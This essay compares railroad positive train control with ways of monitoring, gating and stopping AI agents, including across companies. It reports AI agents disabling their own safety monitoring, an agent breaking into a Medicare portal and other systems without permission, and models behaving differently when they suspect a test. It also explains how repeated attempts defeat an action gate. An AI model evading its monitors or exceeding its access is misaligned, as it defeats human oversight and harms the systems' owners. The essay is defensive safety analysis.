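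Rule-based gates are the monitors whose computation is most clearly independent of the agent's. A rule against deleting backups does not depend on how any AI model interprets the user's request, but such rules cover only the dangers that somebody wrote down. Companies use a second model because it can judge unexpected situations, though its mistakes may resemble the agent's.

### Why two monitors can miss the same thing

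The chance that two monitors both miss a harmful action is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *given that the first did*. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 10 out of 1,000 harmful actions. If the second misses half of what the first misses, both will miss 50. If the two always give the same answer, the second adds nothing, and both will miss 100.

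Software designers learned long ago not to assume that errors in separately written programs are unrelated. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two American universities separately write a program from the same specification, and ran the programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, roughly ten times as many as if their errors had been unrelated. Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers got them wrong without copying each other.

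Identical copies are even worse, because the same fault can disable all of them. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had a backup guidance unit running the same software as the main one. When a number grew too large for the software to handle, the backup shut down, and the main unit followed a fraction of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

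AI models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Buying the monitor from another supplier may therefore help less than expected. The models tested are now old, and exam questions are a poor proxy for reviewing an agent's actions, so the 60% figure is not suitable for a safety calculation for a real monitor.

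Judging an action is also a different task from choosing it. An agent busy with a failed login may overlook that a command deletes customer data, while a copy asked only whether the command is dangerous may notice at once. Anthropic's two-stage gate uses one model for both stages, and the second stage still corrects most of the first stage's false alarms. A copy can therefore catch careless mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from something the model never learned or learned wrongly.

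Two different models will also fail together if neither has the necessary information, such as the unstated limits in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Before paying for a more capable model, a company that wants a second monitor should consider what new information that monitor will have.

A copy may also approve harm that the agent causes deliberately. If training has given the agent a goal that its developer did not intend, the copy probably has the same goal. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with GPT-4 writing code that might contain a deliberate flaw. In one arrangement, GPT-3.5, a weaker model treated as trustworthy, checked the code. In another, a second copy of GPT-4 checked it, with precautions to stop the two copies from cooperating. Both were substantially safer than simpler methods. But a trusted model may be too weak to understand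 a much stronger agent's work, so developers may have to choose between a monitor they can trust and one that can understand what the agent is doing.

### Training an agent to accept being stopped

Developers can also try to make the agent itself cooperate with human control. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. A model would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure, which should discourage it from breaking rules to finish a task.

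Training has an advantage over an outside stop because an agent that reliably accepts correction will do so even on a route where nobody thought to put a gate. Training also adds no delay to each action.

Training an agent to accept being stopped improves the agent but does not add a separate safeguard. It resembles teaching engineers to obey signals, which railroads did for more than a century before PTC without preventing every accident. If the training fails, the agent may do something harmful and also resist being stopped, so the two failures are likely to occur together. An outside stop does not need the agent's agreement. The two methods support each other, since an outside stop is more likely to work when the agent is not trying to get around it.

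A developer also needs to find out whether the training worked, but tests may not show this because models increasingly recognise them. UK AISI found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that accepts shutdown when it suspects a test might behave differently in real use.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to look inside its models during safety tests. In 43% of the test records for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

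In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is less expected than the reverse. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results, and telling it an incorrect purpose made them worse. This suggests that many models misjudge what a test requires of them, which is less worrying than if they deliberately behaved well because they were being tested. The study is weaker evidence about a model that is trying to hide something, because such a model might also behave well in the real situations that the researchers chose to examine.

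Both results affect how confident a developer can be that the agent won't tamper with the gate, but not whether the gate can physically block a call.

### When the operator works against the brake

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. This kind of behaviour is the largest difference between monitoring an agent and protecting a train.

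An engineer may be tired, distracted or wrong about a signal, but rarely wants to defeat the brakes. The engineer would probably be among the first to die in a collision, and disabling PTC can end a career. The 2021 test showed that some engineers will disable it anyway, perhaps to save time, but most of the accidents that led to PTC began with ordinary human error.

Unlike a train's engineer, an AI agent risks neither injury nor the loss of a certificate if it interferes with its monitor. It could do so without wanting freedom or anything like it, because developers train agents to overcome obstacles, and an agent can treat a monitor that blocks the quickest way to finish a task as another obstacle. Taylor and colleagues at the British institute report that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

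An engineer's mistakes are unrelated to PTC's weak points, so a system that works 99.5% of the time will stop the train in about 99.5% of such cases. But an agent can keep trying after a block, so a monitor's error rate on a single attempt can understate the agent's chance of eventually getting through. Suppose a gate misses 1% of harmful attempts, and each new attempt has the same chance of getting through. An agent that makes one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. One that continues until Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks in a session succeeds about 18% of the time, and one with a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time. An agent that learned from each refusal could do better, while one that kept repeating the same command would probably do worse.

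PTC avoids the problem by keeping the train stopped. A company could likewise pause an agent after a single block until a person has reviewed the case. But at the 0.4% false-stop rate that Anthropic measured, an agent making 500 calls would pause unnecessarily about twice. The company could reduce these interruptions by pausing the agent only when the blocked action was irreversible or would have changed the monitor.

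## Making the system work across different owners

A PTC computer that works on its own railroad's track may give no protection on track owned by another company. American trains constantly cross from one company's track to another's. The seven largest freight railroads own about two-thirds of the country's track, but a factory in one company's territory often has customers in another's. According to the Congressional Research Service, freight railroads handle this by trading rights to use each other's lines and sharing the revenue. Amtrak also has a legal right to run its trains on freight lines.

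The company that owns the track is the host, and a company that runs trains on it is a tenant. Many railroads are both. If each railroad had built PTC only for itself, a locomotive might have needed separate equipment for every host, or have had to run unprotected on another host's track. Before 2008, several railroads were moving toward incompatible systems because they were developing train control for their own business reasons. Congress therefore required interoperability, which means a tenant's locomotive must be able to communicate with the host's PTC system and respond to it without stopping where the host's track begins.

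### Three ways to locate a train

Nearly all the railroads chose one of three systems. The freight railroads' satellite-based I-ETMS was a new design, so it does not need an older automatic protection system underneath.

Between Washington and Boston, Amtrak uses a transponder-based system called the Advanced Civil Speed Enforcement System II (ACSES II). It supplements an older system that repeats the signals inside the cab and can enforce them.

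A smaller group of railroads chose Enhanced Automatic Train Control (E-ATC), which also builds on cab signals. In a cab-signal system, an electric current in the rails carries the signal to a receiver on the locomotive, so the track equipment itself determines which stretch of line the train is on.

These differences matter when trains share a line. A freight locomotive that navigates by satellite cannot read Amtrak's transponders without extra equipment. On parts of the line between Washington and Boston, the railroads decided to run two systems on the same track. Amtrak's freight tenants planned to install both systems along the line rather than fit both to the locomotives, which let them keep using their I-ETMS locomotives.

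### What happens at a boundary

Suppose a freight train is about to leave railroad A's track for railroad B's, and both companies use I-ETMS. The companies link their back-office servers, a step railroads call federation, so that B receives the train's details from A and the locomotive receives the limits for the line ahead from B.

The locomotive must receive those limits well before it reaches the boundary. The freight train in the earlier example took about 1,670 metres to stop from 50 mph. If B sets a signal to red 500 metres inside its territory, the computer on A's locomotive must start braking at least 1,170 metres before the boundary, while the train is still on A's track.

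ACSES II depends less on the link between servers because the transponders give the locomotive some of the information directly. According to GAO, I-ETMS railroads had to link their servers before they could begin testing with each other, while ACSES railroads could link theirs before or after the laboratory and field tests. But a railroad's transponders normally end at its property line, so it might have to install some of its own equipment on the neighbour's side to give trains enough warning. In June 2019 about 20 boundaries between Washington and Boston still needed work.

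### The last part to be finished

The federal regulator tracked progress by counting pairs of host and tenant railroads. It counted a pair as complete only when the tenant was using PTC on all of the host's track that required it.

| Date | Pairs complete |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | 38 of 227 (17%) |
| December 2019 | 38% of 229 |
| June 2020 | About 65% |
| September 2020 | 84% of 219 |
| December 2020 | All |

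The total changed partly because railroads could ask the regulator to exempt particular tenants. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) reported both the September figure and the increase since June.

PTC itself was much further along. METRO Magazine's *FRA report finds industry on path to meeting PTC mandate* (2020) reported that PTC was in operation or advanced testing on 96.3% of the required route miles at the end of 2019. A railroad could have PTC running on all its own track while many of its tenants' trains still ran there without it.

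The count of completed pairs made progress look slower than it was. In March 2019 the railroads were already installing equipment for 82 of the 189 unfinished pairs and testing another 89. The count also didn't show how unevenly the work was divided. The largest freight railroads had about 18 tenants each on average, and commuter railroads had about three. At the end of 2019, GAO found that the large freight railroads had completed half of their pairs, but none had finished with every tenant. Five commuter railroads had finished with all of their tenants, and each of them had four or fewer.

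Interoperability came last mainly because two railroads cannot test trains crossing from one's track to the other's until PTC works on both. One company's delay therefore held up its neighbours. In 2015, 16 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed said their progress depended, or might depend, on a large freight railroad or Amtrak.

#### Software that worked only at home

Connecting the systems also exposed faults that had not mattered before. I-ETMS locomotives had enough memory for their own railroad's track data, but not for the data of several large railroads. This prevented the biggest freight companies from running on each other's track with PTC. The supplier delivered a temporary fix in March 2019, seven months late and more than ten years after Congress passed the law. It let the four largest railroads work together, but the locomotives still could not store the data of every I-ETMS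 railroad.

In the Northeast, the main problem was that several suppliers had written ACSES software to fit different railroads' existing equipment, without a common specification. Even two railroads with the same supplier could have different versions. One commuter railroad started its trial service at least three months late because it had to wait for software without critical defects, including trouble recognising a stop message. The railroads also needed a shared way to encrypt their radio messages. In August 2016, Amtrak received a federal grant to develop one, which it planned to introduce in December 2018, but the encryption system was still in the laboratory the following summer.

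#### Too few suppliers and too little free track

Only a few companies could fix such faults. In 2015 the industry had two suppliers of back-office servers, two of onboard computers and three of trackside equipment, and the large freight railroads were their most important customers. One small railroad could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad intervened. A commuter railroad said some of its costs for PTC equipment and expertise had tripled.

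Even with working software, two railroads could test their systems together only when both had trains, crews and track available. One pair might finish its field tests in four days, while another needed weeks because the track was free only at certain times. Chicago was the hardest place to schedule tests, with about 1,200 trains a day on lines that belong to several companies. One commuter route there alternated between the railroad's own track and that of four host railroads. With experience, railroads had cut some tests from two days to one by 2020.

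Tenants also had to wait for hosts to decide whether a tenant needed PTC. A large freight railroad told GAO in 2015 that it was assessing 260 tenants and had so far found four that had to install it. Several small railroads said their hosts had given them little guidance, which made it hard to start. The regulator stayed out of these discussions because it considered them private business arrangements. The discussions mattered a great deal to the small railroads because the equipment cost about $55,000 per locomotive, and some of them ran used locomotives worth $75,000.

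For some railroads, part of the software for crossing boundaries would not be ready by the deadline at the end of 2020. The regulator agreed to let them use some manual procedures in the meantime and still count as finished.

### Finding room on the radio

I-ETMS relies on data radio, and a locomotive can use the same radio across the country only if every railroad that hosts it uses the same band. The railroads had to choose a band before they could order equipment. The freight companies chose frequencies around 220 MHz, which suited their existing infrastructure and the radios they had picked for I-ETMS. They formed a joint company, PTC-220 LLC, to buy the licences.

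The joint company then asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, for more frequencies, arguing that it would run short in busy areas. Other companies already held licences for much of what it wanted. Some objected that they had bought their rights at auction, that the railroads had not properly studied the alternatives, and that the railroads could lease frequencies like anybody else. The railroads replied that if they had to lease, the few sellers could overcharge them, because they would have to buy whatever the price.

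Commuter railroads faced the same difficulty with less money. Many are public agencies, which normally get frequencies from the FCC for free, but private companies held most of the band they now needed. In April 2015 their trade association reported that more than half of them still lacked the frequencies they needed. Some commuter railroads planned to lease frequencies from the freight railroads. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that control of the licences could in principle help the freight railroads keep out competitors, though it knew of no complaint that they had done so.

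Even licensed radios can interfere with each other if they use the same or neighbouring frequencies, whether or not they exchange messages. In May 2015, Amtrak and the freight railroads found possible interference between their systems on the line from New Haven to Boston. The freight industry expected more interference in large cities, where each new PTC system might force railroads that had already finished theirs to redesign their radio networks.

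#### The antenna reviews

The radios needed antennas on poles beside the track. The law requires the FCC to consider how such structures affect the environment and historic places, including sites of religious or cultural importance to Native American tribes. In 2013 the FCC learned that freight railroads had put up about 10,000 poles without the required review, and it asked them to stop putting up unreviewed poles.

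In May 2014 the FCC introduced a faster procedure. The FCC also let the railroads use the poles they had already built, and the railroads agreed to put $10 million into a fund for cultural and historic preservation. The railroads told GAO that they had lost at least a year. The rail regulator had not anticipated the problem either.

It is less clear whether the reviews were still a bottleneck after that. The Congressional Research Service wrote that tens of thousands of antennas needed tribal approval, more than the tribes could review in time. But the FCC said in 2015 that it could handle more applications than the railroads were sending and had received the paperwork for only about 40% of the poles. The review requirement was not new, so the railroads could have avoided at least part of the delay by seeking approval first.

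### Would a single compulsory standard have been faster?

Congress let the railroads choose their own technology, which seems to have caused some of the delays. Railroads in the Northeast would have had an easier time with one specification for ACSES. The freight railroads wrote common standards for I-ETMS, but they had finished only 27 of the 34 by the end of 2014, six years after the law and one year before the original deadline. Many companies were therefore installing equipment before the standards for connecting it were complete.

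But Congress had no finished standard to impose in 2008. A project backed by the regulator had been developing a common design for radio-based signalling since 2005. In January 2009, four suppliers showed that their equipment could work together, but only in a laboratory in Syracuse, New York. If Congress had required that design, the railroads would still have had to turn it into a national system, and Amtrak might have had to replace equipment that already worked.

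The freight railroads' experience is also evidence against the claim. They had all chosen I-ETMS, so they nearly had a single standard, but they still ran into the memory fault, the shortage of suppliers and the antenna problems. In 2015 only five of the railroads in GAO's review expected to finish work on their own track on time, and four of those five were using a system other than I-ETMS. Those four had smaller networks, which probably explains part of their lead. Europe made a common system, ETCS, compulsory, and installation there has been even slower, though this is partly due to cost and the existing national systems.

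A standard covering only the connections between systems would probably have saved time if it had been finished before the deadline was set, because each railroad could have kept its own equipment and suppliers would have had a fixed specification to build to. Choosing one complete design in 2008 would more likely have shifted the delay elsewhere than eliminated it. Either way, each pair of railroads would still have needed time to test on the track whether trains could cross safely from one railroad to the other.

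### Company A's agent in company B's system

AI agents also work in other companies' computer systems. Suppose company A, a café chain, has an agent that orders supplies from company B, a wholesaler. B gives the agent an account in its ordering system. A's action gate blocks any order above $5,000. B lets the account see prices and place orders, but not change prices or see other customers' records.

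One night B's system is slow to confirm an order for $4,000. The agent's software treats the missing reply as a failure, so the agent keeps retrying until it has placed 40 orders. A's gate allows each order because it is under the limit, and B's system accepts them all because A is a good customer, so by morning A owes $160,000.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits it can set | What the agent may attempt | What the account may do in B's system |
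| What it can see | The agent's instructions, reasoning and requests | The requests that arrive and what they change |
| What it can stop | The agent | The account, and any orders that have not shipped |

Neither company can solve the problem alone. If A halts the agent, the 40 orders stay in B's system. If B closes the account, the agent keeps running and may start ordering from another wholesaler. To fix the problem before the trucks leave, B needs to know that an agent is using the account and whom to call at A during the night. If every attempt at the same order also carried the same reference number, B's system could reject the duplicates automatically.

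In PTC, by contrast, the tenant's own locomotive enforces the host's limits. The equivalent for agents would be for B to send its limits to A's gate. If B allowed one order per café per day, the gate would block a second order before it left A. B should still enforce the rule itself, since it can't know how well A maintains its gate.

### What the agent protocols provide

Two protocols cover much of this kind of work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, such as B's ordering system. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one company's agent give tasks to another company's agent.

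MCP and A2A both make it fairly easy to refuse an agent. In the November 2025 version of MCP, B's server can require a token, a digital pass that shows what the agent may do, and reject any request without a valid one. This feature is optional. Under A2A, B's agent can similarly ask for credentials, and it can turn down a task.

B revokes access through ordinary web login standards, by cancelling a token or letting it expire. But some servers accept any unexpired token without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. If tokens last an hour, an agent that B wants to shut out could keep its access for up to an hour and, at one call per second, make up to 3,600 more calls.

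Stopping work already under way is harder. In MCP, A's software can send a notice to cancel an earlier request. B's server should then stop, but it may ignore the notice if it has finished the work or has no way to cancel it. The notice applies only to the sender's own requests, so B cannot use it to stop whatever else A's agent is doing. A2A also lets A ask B's agent to cancel a task, and the agent can reply that this is impossible. Because A2A keeps each agent's internal workings private, A has to rely on B's report that the work has stopped.

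Neither protocol gives B a command that halts A's agent everywhere. Adding one calls for care, because a competitor or a criminal who managed to send it could shut down A's operations. A safer version would let B halt only the work that affects B and would require proof that the command came from B.

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards and proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. The proposal drew on existing login standards, so it was likely to help more with refusing and revoking than with halting. The agency's guidance is generally voluntary, unlike the interoperability requirement for PTC.

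A common standard matters more for agents than it did for trains. The railroads had about 220 pairs to connect and could test each one. A large online service may have millions of customers and cannot test with every customer whose agent might use it, so the stop command would have to work the first time two companies needed it.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

All these arrangements assume that B has agreed to let A's agent in. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission.

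Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using documents that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

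| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time anyone at the agency looked at it | Almost 36 hours |
| From then until the agency confirmed the weakness | About 4 days |

OpenAI sent its email on 10 September to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

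A direct line between the two security teams would have saved the day and a half that OpenAI's email sat in the mailbox, and probably some of the days after that. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because neither side had noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only in a later review of billions of test and training runs. Either organisation could have stopped the agent in June, OpenAI by halting it and Services Australia by taking the portal offline, but each would have needed a monitor that raised the alarm at the time. Avoiding the next 29 days of delay would have required neither a monitor nor a direct line, because OpenAI knew about the breach by then and could have sent an email the same day.

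When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents.

A channel also works only if the company is willing to use it. Nolan (2026) describes an earlier incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

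Some of the needed pieces already exist. Websites can publish a security contact in a standard file, which is more useful if someone monitors that contact at night. Companies can also sign their agents' web requests so that a site can tell who is responsible, as OpenAI began doing with its ChatGPT agent in 2025. For this to help with a misbehaving agent, the company would have to add the signature at a gateway that the agent can't control and that all its traffic must pass through. A site under attack would then at least know whom to call. If the agent found another way onto the internet, its requests would arrive unsigned, and the site would have to treat them like any other unknown visitor's.

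## Installing and testing it on a network already in use

The railroads had to install PTC on lines that carried trains every day, with equipment that suppliers were still designing. Congress gave them seven years, and they took twelve. At the end of 2012, more than halfway to the original deadline, they had spent $2.8 billion, about a fifth of the eventual cost. According to GAO, more than 20 major components were still in development. The railroads had installed about a third of the 38,000 trackside units, but fewer than 1% of the 18,000 locomotives were fully equipped.

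### Unsettled rules and a missing server

The regulator published a draft rule in July 2009 and a final one in January 2010, only three months before the railroads had to submit their implementation plans. The rule used 2008 traffic to decide which lines needed PTC, and a railroad that wanted to drop a line from the list had to show that the line passed two tests. The Association of American Railroads sued over the tests in July 2010 and settled with the regulator in March 2011. The regulator removed the tests in May 2012. After that, a line needed no PTC if it would carry neither passengers nor poisonous gases at the end of 2015. In December 2012 the regulator proposed another change, partly to settle what a train should do if its PTC failed during a trip.

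The rules were therefore still changing four years after the law passed. The lawsuit spared the railroads from equipping a good deal of track, but for almost two years they could not be sure which lines to equip. It probably delayed completion by much less than two years, because every large railroad had lines that clearly needed PTC, and none could switch it on without software that did not yet exist.

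The most important missing piece was the back-office server for I-ETMS, the system the large freight railroads had chosen. In 2010 the railroads expected to have the key components by 2012. In 2013 nearly all the freight railroads GAO interviewed expected the final server in 2014. In September 2015, less than four months before the deadline, GAO reported that the server was still in final testing.

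BNSF was the best prepared of the large railroads. It had worked on PTC before the law, it built and tested in small steps, and it developed its dispatching and back-office software together. In 2013 it was the only one of the four largest freight railroads that still expected to finish on time, and by 2015 none of the four expected to.

### Three rounds of tests and a 5,000-page plan

According to GAO, each railroad had to test its system in three rounds. In the laboratory, engineers checked that each component worked as designed. In the field, they tested each type of locomotive and then the whole system on real track, normally without passengers. In the last round, called revenue service demonstration, the railroad ran PTC on ordinary trains under conditions agreed with the regulator. It could start on part of one line and expand gradually.

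A laboratory cannot reproduce everything that happens on a railroad, and one company told GAO that components behaved differently outdoors. Engineers then had to find the cause, correct it and test again, sometimes changing other parts of the system. Late in the process, in the year before September 2015, laboratory testers still found two safety-critical defects in the onboard software, and railroads suspended their trials in regular service. One small freight railroad found thousands of defects of all kinds.

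The railroads also had to fit this work around their trains. A commuter railroad with a single track and service six days a week could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour gaps at night. Amtrak's earlier project suggests that testing can take years even without a national rush for parts. Amtrak first demonstrated a PTC system on its Michigan line in 1996 and put the system into service in 2001.

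After the tests, the railroad that owned the track wrote a safety plan describing the results, the remaining hazards and how it would address them. The regulator had to approve this plan before certifying the system. Some plans were 5,000 pages long, and the first took about seven months to review.

In 2012 the regulator had ten PTC specialists and one supervisor for 37 railroads. If every railroad had submitted a 5,000-page plan, each specialist would have had 18,500 pages to read. The regulator hired contractors, and by 2015 its technical staff had grown to 13. The regulator could not attend every field test, so it mostly reviewed the test plans and sent people to tests where the plan looked weak or the railroad had no experience. Few railroads had got far enough to submit a safety plan by 2015, which is largely why GAO found no backlog that year.

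The regulator also knew too little about which railroads were falling behind. Until 2015 it relied heavily on annual reports, many of which did not explain a railroad's problems. In May 2015, seven months before the deadline, it set up a task force to track individual railroads.

### What the railroads gave in return for more time

By the summer of 2015, 27 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed wanted an extension. The regulator had warned that it could fine a railroad up to $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish installing the system on a stretch of track. Since 2012 it had been asking Congress for the power to set a separate deadline for each railroad, based partly on how hard the railroad had tried. GAO supported the request. The large freight railroads preferred one new deadline for everybody, because neighbouring railroads with different deadlines would have trouble running over each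 other's lines.

In October 2015 Congress gave the railroads until the end of 2018 to install positive train control. In return, each railroad had to submit a new plan with a schedule and milestones by January 2016, and the regulator could fine a railroad that missed them. The regulator also began requiring quarterly progress reports.

Congress attached much stricter conditions to any time beyond 2018. As GAO lists them, a commuter railroad could get up to two more years only if it had:

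- installed all of its PTC hardware
- acquired the radio frequencies it needed
- trained its employees
- submitted a new schedule
- certified that it would meet that schedule
- started trials in regular service on at least one section of line, or met another test that the regulator accepted.

These conditions seem to have worked. In September 2017, nine years after the law passed, six of the 29 commuter railroads had not begun to put PTC equipment on their locomotives, and eleven had not started training. By the end of 2018, nearly all the railroads had installed everything they needed on locomotives and beside the track. Four had finished completely, and 36 received extensions.

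Progress then slowed, because the remaining work was mostly testing. No other railroad finished between March and December 2019, and 24 of the 42 stayed at the same stage for those nine months, according to GAO. By then, PTC covered 99.8% of Amtrak's required miles and 98.7% of the large freight railroads', but only 54.7% of the commuter railroads', METRO Magazine reported. In February 2020 the regulator named eight railroads that might miss the final deadline, which it had no power to extend, but all eight met it.

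### How Metrolink finished early

Metrolink, the commuter railroad whose train collided at Chatsworth, was among the first to finish. By its own chronology, Metrolink began seeking funding for PTC in September 2008, the month of the collision, before Congress had passed the law. In June 2015 it started running PTC across the whole 341-mile network it owned (Starcic, 2015, *Time Running Out for Commuter Rail Positive Train Control Fix*). Only 29% of commuter railroads were then aiming to meet that year's deadline.

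The federally funded *Technical and Safety Evaluation of the Southern California Regional Rail Authority* (Placencia, Franklin and Moore, 2017) shows that Metrolink's early start on PTC did not spare it the problems other railroads had. The supplier of its dispatching software went out of business in late 2008, and the software could not work with PTC. Metrolink hired a second supplier, which had little experience with such a complex railroad and struggled to combine data from the trains, the track and the back office. Technicians had to update some computers one at a time by hand. The new software once failed to show that a stretch of track was occupied, leaving workers there unprotected for nearly 45 minutes. Metrolink eventually switched to a third supplier.

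The old supplier could not transfer its map of the network either, so Metrolink sent out specially equipped vehicles to compare the computer's map with the real track. It also built a new control centre, because the existing one was too small and was vulnerable to earthquakes, fires and power cuts. Metrolink tried to buy its own radio frequencies, but lawsuits and the seller's bankruptcy held up the purchase until September 2016. Rather than wait, it leased frequencies from the freight railroads' joint company.

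That lease shows what Metrolink did differently. It kept testing under a temporary arrangement while the permanent one was delayed. When it changed control centres, it also kept the older building as a standby and a place to try out new software.

The regulator received Metrolink's safety plan in October 2015 and gave the system conditional certification eleven months later. More than 90% of the first 70,000 or so passenger trips with PTC were successful. Metrolink told the researchers that service got noticeably worse in the first months after it switched to PTC, but declined to say by how much.

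Suppliers resisted giving the study's researchers data, requests for information often went unanswered, and the researchers had no access to full-scale tests or to the safety plan. Their account of the delays is detailed, but their evidence on how well PTC performed comes mostly from Metrolink itself. The study also appeared in July 2017, too late to help much with the first deadline. Schanoes recalls in *A Trojan Horse of a different color* that it was supposed to give other railroads a set of best practices by about the end of 2015.

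### Could the others have been faster?

Metrolink shows that a determined railroad could get PTC running on its own track in less than seven years, using the same system as the large freight railroads. But Metrolink had fewer than 100 locomotives, while the freight railroads had to equip thousands and connect with far more tenants. BNSF had a head start of several years and still missed the first deadline, which is strong evidence that seven years was too short for a national freight network.

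Money explains little of the freight railroads' delay, since none of the four largest told GAO that funding was a problem. Money mattered more for smaller companies. One small freight railroad expected PTC to cost $32 million, as much as ten years of its capital projects. Five of the 13 commuter railroads said they had limited resources and put repairs, such as work on bridges, ahead of PTC. That choice was not unreasonable, because PTC was likely to prevent few deaths on a small railroad and a bridge failure might endanger many people.

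Other evidence suggests that some railroads could have acted sooner. Testing is hard to speed up, yet in late 2017 fourteen commuter railroads planned to start field tests less than a year before the 2018 deadline. In the regulator's experience, a railroad needed one to three years to get from the start of field tests to trials in regular service. The first six commuter railroads to do so took seven months on average, but several of them were small. Some of the late starters had trouble hiring, and one large railroad spent a year and a half looking for an expert, but hiring trouble is a weaker excuse for being late in 2017 than in 2012.

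The railroads also had little to gain from finishing first. The freight industry worried that the first company to switch on PTC would lose capacity to the system's faults before its competitors did. The penalties for finishing late were tiny. From 2017 to mid-2019, the regulator imposed fines totaling nearly $400,000, about 0.003% of what the industry spent on PTC.

Several railroads told GAO in 2015 that an extension would not change their schedules. This could mean that they were already working as fast as they could, or that they did not take the deadline seriously. The burst of installation before the end of 2018 suggests that at least some commuter railroads could have worked faster. Some of the five extra years were probably unavoidable for the freight railroads, whose software was not ready, but much less of that time was unavoidable for commuter railroads that waited nine years to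 start equipping their locomotives.

### Three accidents before the work was finished

During the delay, people died in accidents that PTC could have prevented. The NTSB investigated 22 such accidents between the law's passage and 2018. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB Amtrak engineer distracted by radio talk lost awareness of curve* (2016) put the number of deaths at 37 as of May 2016.

Eight of those people died in the Philadelphia derailment of May 2015, which also sent 185 people to hospital. Amtrak had been using its PTC system on parts of the route since 2000, but not at the curve where the train derailed. NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188* (2016) explains why an alert engineer took the curve at more than twice the speed limit. For six minutes the engineer had listened on the radio as the driver of a nearby train, whose windscreen had been smashed, asked for help. The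 investigators concluded that the engineer most likely lost track of the train's position and thought it had already passed the curve and reached a stretch with a 110 mph limit. A year after the derailment, Amtrak had PTC on all but 56 miles of the line between Washington and Boston, including the curve.

#### A new line that opened without PTC

In December 2017 an Amtrak train was making the first regular passenger trip over a new stretch of line near DuPont, Washington. PTC was not yet working there, and the law did not require it until the end of 2018. The train took a 30 mph curve at about 78 mph and fell from a bridge onto a highway, killing three passengers and injuring 65 people on the train and the road.

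The engineer knew about the curve, but had driven the route in that direction only once before, in the dark. The engineer planned to start braking at a sign about a mile before the curve, but missed the sign. According to NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019), an alarm then sounded because the train was going too fast, 27 seconds before it reached the curve. The locomotive was a new model, and the engineer had never heard this alarm or practised responding to it. The engineer spent most of the next 20 seconds studying the screens, and understood the alarm about five seconds before the curve.

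The alarm had drawn the engineer's eyes off the track just when the engineer needed to watch it. PTC would have braked the train whether or not the engineer understood the warning. The railroad and the public agencies could have waited for PTC before opening the line, so the difficulty of installing PTC contributed less to this accident than to the one in Philadelphia.

#### The signals that CSX switched off

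The collision at Cayce, South Carolina, happened because of the installation work. In February 2018 the freight railroad CSX switched off the signals on about 23 miles of line for three days to install PTC components. Trains kept running, and the dispatcher gave them permission by radio, as on a line without signals.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Collision of Amtrak Train P09103 and CSX Train F77703* describes how a switch left in the wrong position sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train. At about 1:40 in the morning, the freight train backed off the main line into a storage track. Its conductor reset a nearby switch but left the one the train had just used set for the storage track. At 1:51 the conductor told the dispatcher that all the switches were back in their normal positions. The freight train's engineer later doubted this, and was walking towards the switch with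 a torch when the Amtrak train came round a curve at 57 mph. The collision killed the Amtrak train's engineer and conductor and injured 74 other people, according to Insurance Journal's *Investigators Blame CSX Safety Lapses for Fatal Amtrak Collision in South Carolina* (2019).

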